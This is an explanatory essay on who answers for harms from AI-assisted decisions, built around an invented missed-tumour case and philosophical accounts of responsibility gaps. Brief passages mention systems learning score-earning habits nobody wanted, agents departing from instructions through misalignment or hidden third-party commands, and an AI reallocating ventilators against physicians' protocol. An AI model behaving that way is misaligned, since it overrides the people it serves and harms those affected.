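# Who Is Responsible for Decisions Made with AI? Human Accountability for Systems Trained by People

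## What does it mean to be responsible for a decision made with AI?

Responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, a subject in moral philosophy and law, concerns who must answer for a harmful decision, who deserves blame for it and who has to pay when an AI system contributed to it. The contribution may be advice, a score, a draft or an action, and the decision counts as AI-assisted whether or not a person approved the result. Most of these systems learned from people. The developer, the organisation that built the system, trained it instead of writing rules for it to follow. Training means running a program that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit human examples, human ratings or a goal that humans chose. People therefore shaped the system at many points, but none of them specified what it would do in any particular case. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what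 this means for responsibility.

### One missed tumour

In an invented case, a hospital buys a system that reads breast scans. The developer trained it on scans that radiologists had labelled as clear or suspicious. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on real patients. The system marks a woman's scan clear and drafts a one-line report. A radiologist is the reviewer, who can approve, change or reject what the system proposes. The hospital schedules about thirty seconds for her to review a scan like this one. She looks at the scan, agrees with the system and signs the report. The scan shows a small tumour, which another hospital finds fourteen months later, after it has spread.

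The delay can lower a patient's chance of survival and make her care more expensive. Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, puts five-year survival above 99 percent when doctors catch breast cancer before it spreads. Two years of care for an insured American woman cost about $97,000 for an early cancer and $183,000 for one at the last stage.

Many people helped to cause this harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a broad test, under which a cause is any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The reviewer's signature is a cause by this test, and so is the hospital's schedule. Suppose also that, years earlier, one of the labelling radiologists marked two faint tumours of the same rare type as clear, and that with correct labels the system would have flagged this scan. Then that radiologist and the system are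 causes too. None of this settles who did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect, and who may deserve no blame for it.

The reviewer may still be answerable, meaning that others can rightly ask her to explain and justify what happened. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, gives the example of a man who tells you that he drove into your parked car. It would be too early to blame him, because he may have swerved to avoid a child, or his steering may have failed although he maintained it well. But you can expect him to tell you which it was, and you can criticise him if he walks off without explaining. On this account, people have to answer even for harm they cause by faultless accident, so the patient can ask the reviewer why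 she signed before anybody knows whether she did anything wrong. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, goes further and bases responsibility itself on the ability to answer. For him, a responsible being is one that can offer a justification or an excuse for what it did, even a poor one.

A person deserves blame, or is blameworthy, when her answer is not good enough, usually because of a fault such as malice, recklessness or negligence. A reviewer who was reading her messages while she signed is blameworthy, but one who looked hard for her thirty seconds and missed a tumour that most specialists would also have missed is answerable without being blameworthy. The hospital is not at fault merely for buying the system. Blackstone describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the scans first, and the screening found 29% more cancers with no more false alarms.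 But managers would be at fault if they set the thirty-second limit despite their own radiologists' warnings.

Someone is accountable when others may require her to answer for what happened and to make amends or accept a sanction. Suppose the hospital's director took up the post a week after the scan. She had no part in the mistake and deserves no blame for it, but the patient can still demand an apology and free treatment from her, because she now speaks for the hospital. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who distinguishes a fit target of blame from the person who "carries the can". Writers use "accountability" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean that a person deserves resentment and demands for apology, which is closer to what other writers call blameworthiness.

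Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and it does not always match fault. An employer is often liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, allows for such vicarious responsibility even where the responsible party contributed nothing to the cause. In criminal law, a man can be guilty of being "found drunk in any highway" even if police officers carried him there, a rule that *Legal and Moral Responsibility* objects to. Conversely, a guest who carelessly breaks a vase deserves blame but commits no crime of damage unless he acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

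### Control and knowledge

Two conditions separate people who merely caused a harm from those who deserve blame for it. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces both conditions through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually treat each condition as necessary for responsibility and the two together as sufficient. The guest who broke the vase is not to blame if a running child knocked him into it, because he lacked control, or if someone had just put it behind the door he opened, because he lacked knowledge.

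The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of philosophers called attributionists, some of whom think people can deserve blame even for things outside their control, as long as those things reflect their attitudes or judgements. In most of the argument about AI, though, people accept the two conditions and disagree about who meets them.

The reviewer had the power to reject the system's result, but only thirty seconds in which to do it. If no radiologist could reliably find such a tumour in that time, her power was a formality, and the people who set the schedule had more control over the outcome than she did.

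Ignorance does not always excuse people, because they can be to blame for being ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a wall button at a fitness centre, believing it works the lights. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John had thrown away the staff booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say his ignorance does not fully excuse him. The same would apply to a hospital that never opened the developer's report on the system's weaknesses.

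Philosophers disagree about how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Some require a belief that an event of just this kind might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. The difference matters here because some of the people involved know much more than others. An engineer who has read the test results knows that the system will miss some tumours, so she meets even the stricter requirement, although she cannot name a single patient. A labeller who knows only that sloppy labels could somehow hurt someone meets only the looser one.

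### How much the system does on its own

Control also depends on how the hospital uses the system. Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI systems by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Four degrees are enough for questions of responsibility.

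With advice, the radiologist reads the scan herself and can ignore the system's second opinion. With approval, the system produces the verdict, but nothing happens until the reviewer signs. The missed tumour is a case of approval. (Feng and colleagues' "approver" has less to do, because the system asks for a go-ahead only in specified risky situations.) With supervision, the system sends out reports on its own while a radiologist watches the overall figures and can stop it. She might notice that it has flagged suspiciously few scans this month, but she will not notice that it missed one woman's tumour.

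Under full delegation, reports go out without a radiologist looking at them. A European certification from September 2026 already lets a system from the company Vara report on normal breast scans in 32 countries without a radiologist's direct review, according to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026).

The same system could make the same mistake at any of the four degrees, and the patient would have to question different people at each. Under approval she can ask the reviewer, but under full delegation there is no reviewer, so she has to ask whoever decided that the scan didn't need one. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a deliberate design choice, separate from how capable the system is. For example, a developer can make a very capable system stop and ask at every step. So when a system acts on its own, some developer or deployer chose to let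 it, and the patient can ask them to defend that choice.

### What people do when they train a system

"Trained by people" covers several jobs, which different people do, often in different organisations and years apart.

First, the developer's data team obtains several hundred thousand old scans from a few partner hospitals to use as examples. The team can foresee that the system will do worse on patients who are rare in the collection, such as women with unusually dense breast tissue, and it can count how many of them there are. But it cannot foresee every hospital that will later buy the system, or how patients there will differ from those in the scans.

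Then radiologists label the scans, marking each one clear or outlining what looks suspicious. They know that some of their labels are wrong, because radiologists disagree with each other and some early tumours are barely visible. But they cannot work out what effect one wrong label will have, because it mixes with the effects of all the others. Usually the effect vanishes, but occasionally it persists, as it did with the two faint tumours.

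Engineers choose the objective, the formula that scores the system's errors during training. They might make one missed tumour count as much as twenty false alarms. The system gives each scan a number for how suspicious it looks. The training program compares this number with the label, computes the penalty and shifts the system's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller. It repeats this millions of times. After training, the engineers or the hospital set a threshold, the number above which the system marks a scan suspicious. Suppose tests on 10,000 scans show that one threshold misses six tumours, while a lower one misses three but calls back 500 more healthy women for further examination. Whoever chooses between them can foresee fairly precisely how often each will cause harm, though nobody can foresee which women will be harmed.

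A system that only sorts scans may need no more training than this. One that writes text, like the hospital's drafted reports, usually goes through two more stages of training. Raters, perhaps doctors the developer pays by the hour, read pairs of drafts and pick the better one. A rater who likes concise reports can guess that she is encouraging brevity, but she can't foresee that, after thousands of such choices, the system will write "no abnormality" where a more hesitant sentence would have made the reviewer look again.

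The last stage is reinforcement learning. The system produces many drafts, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often comes from a second model that engineers trained to predict the raters' choices, since no team of raters could read so many drafts. People are therefore shaping behaviour that they mostly never look at. Engineers know from experience that a system can pick up unwanted habits that earn high scores, but they seldom know in advance which habits those will be.

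Porter and colleagues describe the result as a system that reaches its goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which makes its outputs harder to predict than those of ordinary software. The designers' distance from the people affected makes the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that designers of automated decision systems rarely see how the decisions affect people, and that the effects may come years later. The reviewer, by contrast, has the patient's scan in front of her but took no part in the choices that produced the system's verdict.

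### The slogan from IBM

Popular discussion of responsibility for AI decisions tends to start from the claim that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore "never make a management decision". People attribute the quotation to a 1979 IBM training manual, on weak evidence. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced it to a photograph posted on Twitter in February 2017. A flood destroyed the original page in 2019, and an IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy. Even so, Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making* on IBM's own website, opens with the quotation and credits the manual.

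Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, thinks the slogan is backwards. Companies can record everything a computer does and rewrite or scrap it after a single mistake, and nobody would tolerate treating human workers that way. The only thing missing is social punishment, which Masley considers just a clumsy way to improve behaviour. Much of this is right for future patients, because the developer can retrain the system on the scan it got wrong. But retraining does nothing for the woman whose tumour spread. She is owed an explanation and perhaps money, neither of which a corrected system can provide. Masley's own examples suggest that the company could, since people complain to the company when a driverless car runs over a cat.

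People who repeat the slogan usually believe that machines cannot be responsible and that some human always is, but the text contains only the first claim. The supposed 1979 page doesn't address who is responsible when a computer makes the decision anyway, because its remedy was to keep computers out of such decisions.

Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system is not a moral agent, a being that can be morally responsible for what it does, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They conclude that moral responsibility and liability must lead back to people and institutions, "unless we are to allow that responsibility can simply evaporate". This conclusion assumes that someone must always be responsible. Someone could agree that machines are never responsible but think that sometimes nobody is. This is the idea of a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame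 although nobody meets the conditions for it. Someone else could think that a human will always be responsible but expect future machines to share that responsibility. The belief that machines are never responsible and the belief that a human always is therefore need separate arguments.

The belief that some human is always responsible is also easier to defend for some kinds of responsibility than for others. In the missed-tumour case, the reviewer and the managers who wrote her schedule are among those who are answerable. Blameworthiness is harder to establish. If the labellers were careful, the developer published its error rates, the managers followed the best advice available and the reviewer did what a good radiologist does in thirty seconds, each of them may have a satisfactory answer, even though someone could have found the patient's cancer. The patient might blame the hospital, whatever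 its staff did as individuals, but a hospital is not a human being. Porter and colleagues treat an institution's moral agency as ultimately reducible to that of its members, and anyone who rejects this can blame the hospital without blaming any person in it.

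## Can an AI system cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

If everyone involved in the missed tumour was careful, the patient may have nobody to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004), which introduced the term, argued that learning machines will produce many harms like this and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot deal with them.

### How control passes from maker to user

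The argument starts from a demanding version of the control condition, under which a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

The next premise is that control of an ordinary machine passes from the maker to the operator through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict its behavior and decide how to act. When she switches the machine on, she accepts responsibility for the behavior the manual describes. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. The manual doesn't have to be written. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

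This arrangement does not work for a machine that learns in use. What the machine does after a year depends on what it has encountered during that year, so the maker cannot describe it in advance for the operator to look up. Neither has enough control over a particular action to be responsible for it. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame them anyway, and he doesn't expect society to give up such machines. Some harms will therefore have no responsible party.

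He describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix any error. The trainer of a neural network cannot read what the network has learned and has to infer it from tests. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. The argument therefore applies less strongly to the breast-scan system if it stays fixed after delivery, because the developer's test results still describe the system the hospital is using.

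### The Mars vehicle, the lift and the cancer test

Matthias begins with a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. A sandstorm obscures the view, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. In his second version, the vehicle learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it later steers around ground that looks difficult. It falls into a hole again, this time without a command from the technician. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on images it collected on Mars.

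Nobody is responsible in either version, but it isn't obvious that anybody should be. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under our theories and how much we strongly intuit there should be. A storm that destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution leaves no gap, because nobody reasonably expects to find a culprit, and the lost vehicle looks like a similar case.

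In Matthias's lift example, someone does suffer harm. Lifts in a tall office building learn traffic patterns by trial and error, for instance by waiting at floor 34 during a conference there. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but not what a lift will do on a given afternoon. Some errors are also unavoidable, because learning by trial and error involves making them. Matthias concludes that the maker is not responsible for this particular wait, but he allows in a footnote that it might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. This is a significant concession, because a maker who can warn buyers about a danger has foreseen it.

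The third example resembles the missed tumour, except that the error is a false alarm. A program looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, so some healthy people will hear that they have cancer. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for this, because he shifted the errors in the less dangerous direction and everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. Matthias may well be right, but this verdict has little to do with lost control. The programmer controlled the balance between the two errors, and his defence is that he chose well, which other people can examine and reject.

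Matthias rejects the remedy of having a pathologist check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He argues that the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas, and that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. He is right about the rural clinic, but a machine can also be useful alongside experts. The Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers when AI read the scans first, in a country that has plenty of radiologists. Still, a hospital that buys a system to save its radiologists' time cannot also have them read each scan as if the system weren't there. Matthias adds that some machines act too fast or use too much information for anyone to supervise, such as the controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

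### A war crime without a criminal

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues by elimination that an AI system can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It identified them correctly and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

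Sparrow first considers the programmers, who are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander who launched the aircraft is harder to rule out. Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" only means hard to predict, the weapon is like long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who decided to fire is still responsible for the people they kill. But he finds it odd to treat a smart weapon as merely an inaccurate one. If the machine really chooses its own targets, he says, the officer would take the punishment for decisions he did not control. That leaves the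 machine, which Sparrow rules out because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a machine could be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility without being responsible itself. Child soldiers make their own decisions in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children don't understand enough to be responsible for killing.

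The comparison with child soldiers partly weakens Sparrow's argument. Most people would blame a commander more for arming ten-year-olds than for leading adults, because he gave lethal decisions to people who could not be responsible for them. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon seems open to the same charge. Sparrow can accept that and still say that nobody is responsible for the particular killing. He thinks this matters a great deal in war, where the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. He therefore concludes that armies should not use such weapons at all, whereas Matthias expects society to go on using learning machines.

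Several philosophers have tried to restore human responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for it in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of high office. The relatives would then have someone to hold accountable, though agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that work without human supervision but might allow some supervised ones under strict conditions.

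Sparrow's concession matters more than his conclusion for the breast-scan system, because the system is hard to predict but has no aims of its own that could replace the hospital's. A hospital that uses it accepts that it will miss some tumours, much as the officer accepts that some shells will go astray.

### Is the missed tumour a responsibility gap?

Da Silva reports three conditions that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed for a responsibility gap. First, a "merely minimal agent" (one that can act on goals but cannot be morally responsible) does something. Second, no one is responsible for what it did. Third, a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which don't act on goals.

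The breast-scan system probably does not meet even the first condition. It computes a number and drafts a line of text, and the report reached the patient only because the reviewer signed it. But suppose marking a scan clear counts as doing something.

The other two conditions are hard to meet together, at least if "responsible" means blameworthy. If the tumour was so faint that most specialists would have missed it, the third condition fails, because a human reader would not have been to blame either. If the tumour was plain to see, the third condition holds, but the reviewer who looked at the scan and signed is probably to blame, so the second condition fails. If a radiologist would have found the tumour in five minutes but not in thirty seconds, the question is whether the managers who set the time limit are to blame.

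Suppose a clinic fully delegates the reading of some scans to an AI system, so no radiologist looks at them, and the system misses an obvious tumour because of a quirk that careful testing did not reveal. A human who missed that tumour would be blameworthy, but here perhaps nobody is. If breast screening has a real responsibility gap, it is most likely to be in cases like this. Vara's system is already certified for this kind of use, so such cases could soon occur.

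Even then, the managers who let the system report alone are answerable for that choice. If "responsible" means answerable, the second condition almost never holds.

### Four gaps and their causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that learning machines are only one of their causes.

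The gap he described is the culpability gap, in which people did something wrong but each has a legitimate excuse. One cause is the number of people involved. A crash in a partly automated car may involve the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data the system uses, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Another is that the system is opaque and unpredictable, which makes it harder for any of them to meet the conditions of intention, foresight and control. Both causes can arise without a learning machine. Da Silva repeats Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

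A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their decisions to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean something close to answerability. Their example is a doctor who uses an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it. Often the system's designers couldn't explain it either, and companies may keep even the parts their engineers do understand secret for commercial reasons.

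The public accountability gap affects governments, which owe citizens an explanation of official decisions. Case officers used to deal with citizens directly and had considerable discretion. As agencies automate, much of that discretion moves to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who manage the data. Their work is harder for the public to examine, and many work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention contractors for American welfare systems who could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

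The active responsibility gap arises when people who build or use AI don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that considering a product's effects on people's privacy is not her job. Engineering and business culture can teach people to think this way. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which professional bodies publish ethical guidelines for AI but the people who build and run the systems don't know the guidelines exist.

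Da Silva objects to grouping all these gaps together because they need different remedies. Explaining why the system marked the scan clear would close the moral accountability gap but leave the culpability gap unchanged. The active responsibility gap may even close the culpability gap, because a manager who never considered patients she should have considered was negligent, which gives the patient someone to blame. In the missed-tumour case, the moral accountability gap may be the hardest to avoid. Although the reviewer can say why she signed, perhaps nobody can explain why the system gave that scan such a low score.

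### A theorem about shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, tried to prove mathematically that some groups of people and AI agents must have a gap. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the members of the group, and they require any legitimate division to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** a member gets a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
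- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents react to each other. In a hospital, for example, a diagnostic model might pass its results to a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. Each AI agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The value *a* is the lowest product of these two scores among the AI agents in the loop.

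Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee the loop's outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. Under their second axiom, no member's share of responsibility can exceed that limit either. A loop with *n* members can therefore bear at most *n*(1 − *a*) of the responsibility, but the fourth axiom requires the shares to total exactly 1. If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, no division of responsibility satisfies both axioms. With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. At *a* = 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility falls to nobody. Audits and transparency rules cannot change this unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

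None of the paper's three basic examples crosses the threshold. In the introduction, a patient dies after an AI system reallocates ventilators against the physicians' protocol, but the simplified hospital in the formal analysis has an *a* of only 0.175. A financial trading group comes close at 0.621, and Tibebu and Shemtaga have to raise its agents' autonomy to produce a gap. In a government office where officials review all AI output before acting, there is no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply however autonomous the systems are. It doesn't apply to the missed tumour either, unless the reviewer's corrections change what the system does next within the same decision.

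The theorem also assumes that the pattern of influence within the group stays fixed and that the feedback settles into a single stable state. Real organisations may not work like this. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 computer-generated groups. The tests confirm that the model behaves as they say, but don't show that any hospital or bank resembles it.

Their divisions can also assign shares of responsibility to AI agents. In the hospital example, the one physician in the loop can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility for an outcome that only the loop affects, so the rest must go to the two models. Anyone who thinks machines cannot be responsible will therefore see a responsibility gap even far below the threshold.

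The more serious problem is the foreseeability bound. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, killing the stranger. The probability of this was one in six, so the axiom limits the man's share of the responsibility to one sixth. If nobody else took part, no one bears the other five sixths, even though no AI system was involved. The axiom treats a small probability as if it were poor foresight, when the man knew exactly what risk he was imposing. A developer who knows that its system misses six tumours in every 10,000 scans would bear at most 0.06 percent of the responsibility for a miss. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold depends on the members' probabilities adding up to at least 1, and for rare errors they usually won't.

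### Predicting an output and foreseeing an error

Matthias makes much the same mistake when he dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote. Even if we knew that 97 percent of lifts operate within 1 percent of their best performance, he says, errors would still be possible, so the figure would not be a useful answer to the question of responsibility.

But people are often responsible for harm that they could predict only statistically. A bus company that skips its brake inspections cannot say which bus will crash, when, or who will be on it. It is still to blame for the crash, because it should have known that worn brakes cause crashes and it could have inspected them. So the first premise of the argument is too strong. To be responsible, the company needed only to know that harm of this kind could follow and to be able to do something about it.

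In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not predict the gallop. But it could have foreseen that a robot that changes how it walks might hit a child in a small flat, and it could have limited the robot's speed.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It argues that neither the developer nor the user can predict what an agent will do, because it may depart from its instructions through misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended), hidden commands from third parties, invented information or simple error. But these are known kinds of failure, so a developer can test for each of them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about lawyers whose AI tools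 invent material for court filings. It treats the inventions as a calculable result of how the models work and what people put into them, so lawyers cannot claim they were unimaginable. Companies' records may also show what they foresaw. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that manufacturers' internal risk assessments are routinely used in product liability cases as evidence of which hazards were known or knowable.

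*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) takes the opposite view, that emergent behaviour makes a manufacturer's foresight tenuous. This view is more convincing, and the reply to Matthias weaker, when a system can do a wider range of things. A scan reader can do little wrong except miss a tumour or raise a false alarm, but an agent that can write programs, send messages and spend money can go wrong in far more ways. Its developer can foresee that it might do something harmful, but that is true of almost any machine and doesn't help the developer choose a precaution. Still, a developer that cannot predict how its agent might fail knows that it can't, and it could restrict what the agent may do or delay its release.

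Nobody is to blame for some harms, even ones everyone foresaw, because the risk was worth taking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view from the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller would accept it for AI if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument comes close to assuming what it needs to show. Engineers have established standards of reasonable care for bridges, but people are still arguing about what counts as reasonable care for AI.

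The choice of threshold for the breast-scan system is a small example. Suppose the hospital had good reasons to choose the setting that misses more tumours but calls back fewer healthy women. If the system misses a woman's tumour that the other setting would have caught, she may have nobody to blame. But somebody at the hospital knew this would happen to some women and decided it was acceptable, and she can ask that person why.

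## Why might people answer for harm they could not foresee?

Suppose that, in the clinic where no radiologist looks at the scans, the quirk that careful testing missed involves a new model of pacemaker. When this pacemaker appears on a scan, the system gives a low score to anything near it, including one woman's obvious tumour. The developer had tested the system with older pacemakers and found no problem. The clinic's director knew the system would miss some tumours, but neither she nor anyone else had reason to expect it to miss one like this. Philosophers have proposed several grounds on which she or someone else might still be responsible.

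### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

One reason is tracing, which takes responsibility for a harm back to someone's earlier choice. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control over the car and barely noticed the child. But she chose to drink and then to drive, so her loss of control does not excuse her. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. People who release a learning system choose to do so knowing that they are giving up some control and foresight.

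In the drunk driver's case, tracing connects two acts of the same person. With AI, tracing has to go through a system that does a task in someone's place. Porter calls the system a proxy and the people who hand the task over its principals. A self-driving car is a proxy because its instructions leave a lot open and the car decides the rest on the road. A washing machine isn't one, because its maker and user have between them already decided what it will do.

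In Porter's main example, Jacinta takes her self-driving car to the supermarket. Striped shadows from a row of trees keep the sensors from detecting a small child for a few seconds. The car then alerts Jacinta to take over, too late for her to do anything, and injures the child. Engineers had set the limits of the car's behaviour, regulators had approved it for the road, and Jacinta had told it to drive. Porter counts all of them as principals and holds that the injury is as attributable to them as if they had acted personally, because they authorised the car to act in their place. Only setting something in motion would not be enough. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

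"Attributable" means only that the principals are open to moral appraisal and must justify their decisions, which is close to answerability. Porter treats blame as a further question. A principal escapes it only if she was not negligent, the assessment of the risk considered moral matters such as who would bear it, and her purpose justified imposing the risk. Jacinta is to blame if she was showing off the new car, but perhaps not if she chose it because it was safer or polluted less.

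The claim about answerability is more convincing than the one about blame. The clinic's director let a system read scans in place of radiologists, so the patient can fairly ask her to defend that decision. But suppose the self-driving car drives more safely than Jacinta. If she had driven to the supermarket herself, for fun, and hit the child through no fault of her own, few people would blame her. It is hard to see why she deserves blame for letting a safer car take over. Porter argues that machines impose a different kind of risk, because they can behave in surprising ways with nobody in control and cause accidents that a human driver would have avoided. That is true, but they also prevent accidents that human drivers cause.

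The drunk driver is a misleading model for most uses of AI because she had done something wrong before she hit anybody. She should have known that drunk drivers kill people, and she had no good reason to take the risk. The director may have had excellent reasons. If the clinic could not find enough radiologists and the system detected more cancers than the overworked ones already there, nobody can fairly criticise the decision to use it. The patient can still trace the harm back to that decision to find out whom to ask about it, but whether that person deserves blame depends on her answer.

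### The lorry driver

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it (the causation clause) and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause). He calls this strict answerability because it requires no fault. It also does not require that she earlier chose to give up control.

His model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people, so he meets both clauses. The child's parents can therefore require him to answer. His answer can be short, perhaps that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. He owes them this answer even if they already know he was careful, because they may need to hear it from him. Strict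 answerability differs from strict liability in law, where taking care is no defence, because the driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

To explain why the driver owes the parents anything, Kiener borrows an idea from John Gardner, the legal philosopher who based responsibility on the ability to answer. Gardner thought that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it, so they should do the next best thing. A mother who had reason to take her children to the beach today, but couldn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The lorry driver cannot bring the child back, but he too should do the next best thing. He must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, since that would wrong the parents a second time. Answering their questions is a way to avoid this.

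This step is open to dispute, because the mother did not do what she had reason to do, whereas the driver, as Kiener accepts, took all the care that his duty required. The argument works only if the driver also had a reason not to hit the child at all, however careful he was, and he plausibly did. The philosopher David Shoemaker still denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects no judgement of his and gives him no grounds to drive differently in future. Someone who agrees with Shoemaker could say that shrugging is wrong simply because it is unkind. But a passer-by who shrugged would also be unkind, and the parents could not demand an account of the accident from him as they can from the driver. This difference supports Kiener, who presents strict answerability as the best explanation of such cases, not as something he can prove.

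In the pacemaker case, the director and the developer both contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against missed tumours. They are answerable even though neither had thought about this model of pacemaker. Kiener asks them for an honest account of what they did and why they thought it was right, which is easier than explaining the system's low score, and they don't have to explain that.

### Too many people to ask

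Many other people also meet the two clauses. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so Carol and Dan both contributed to it and both are answerable. A real car also involves testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

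Kiener does not think that each extra person reduces what the others owe. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility can be divided "like a pie". On this view, Carol and Dan are each fully answerable for the crash. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem depends on the opposite assumption, that everyone's shares add up to exactly 1. If answerability can't be divided into shares, the theorem cannot show that any of it is missing. Kiener still thinks the size of someone's contribution matters, because it can make that person's duty to answer stronger or weaker and determine whom the victim should approach first.

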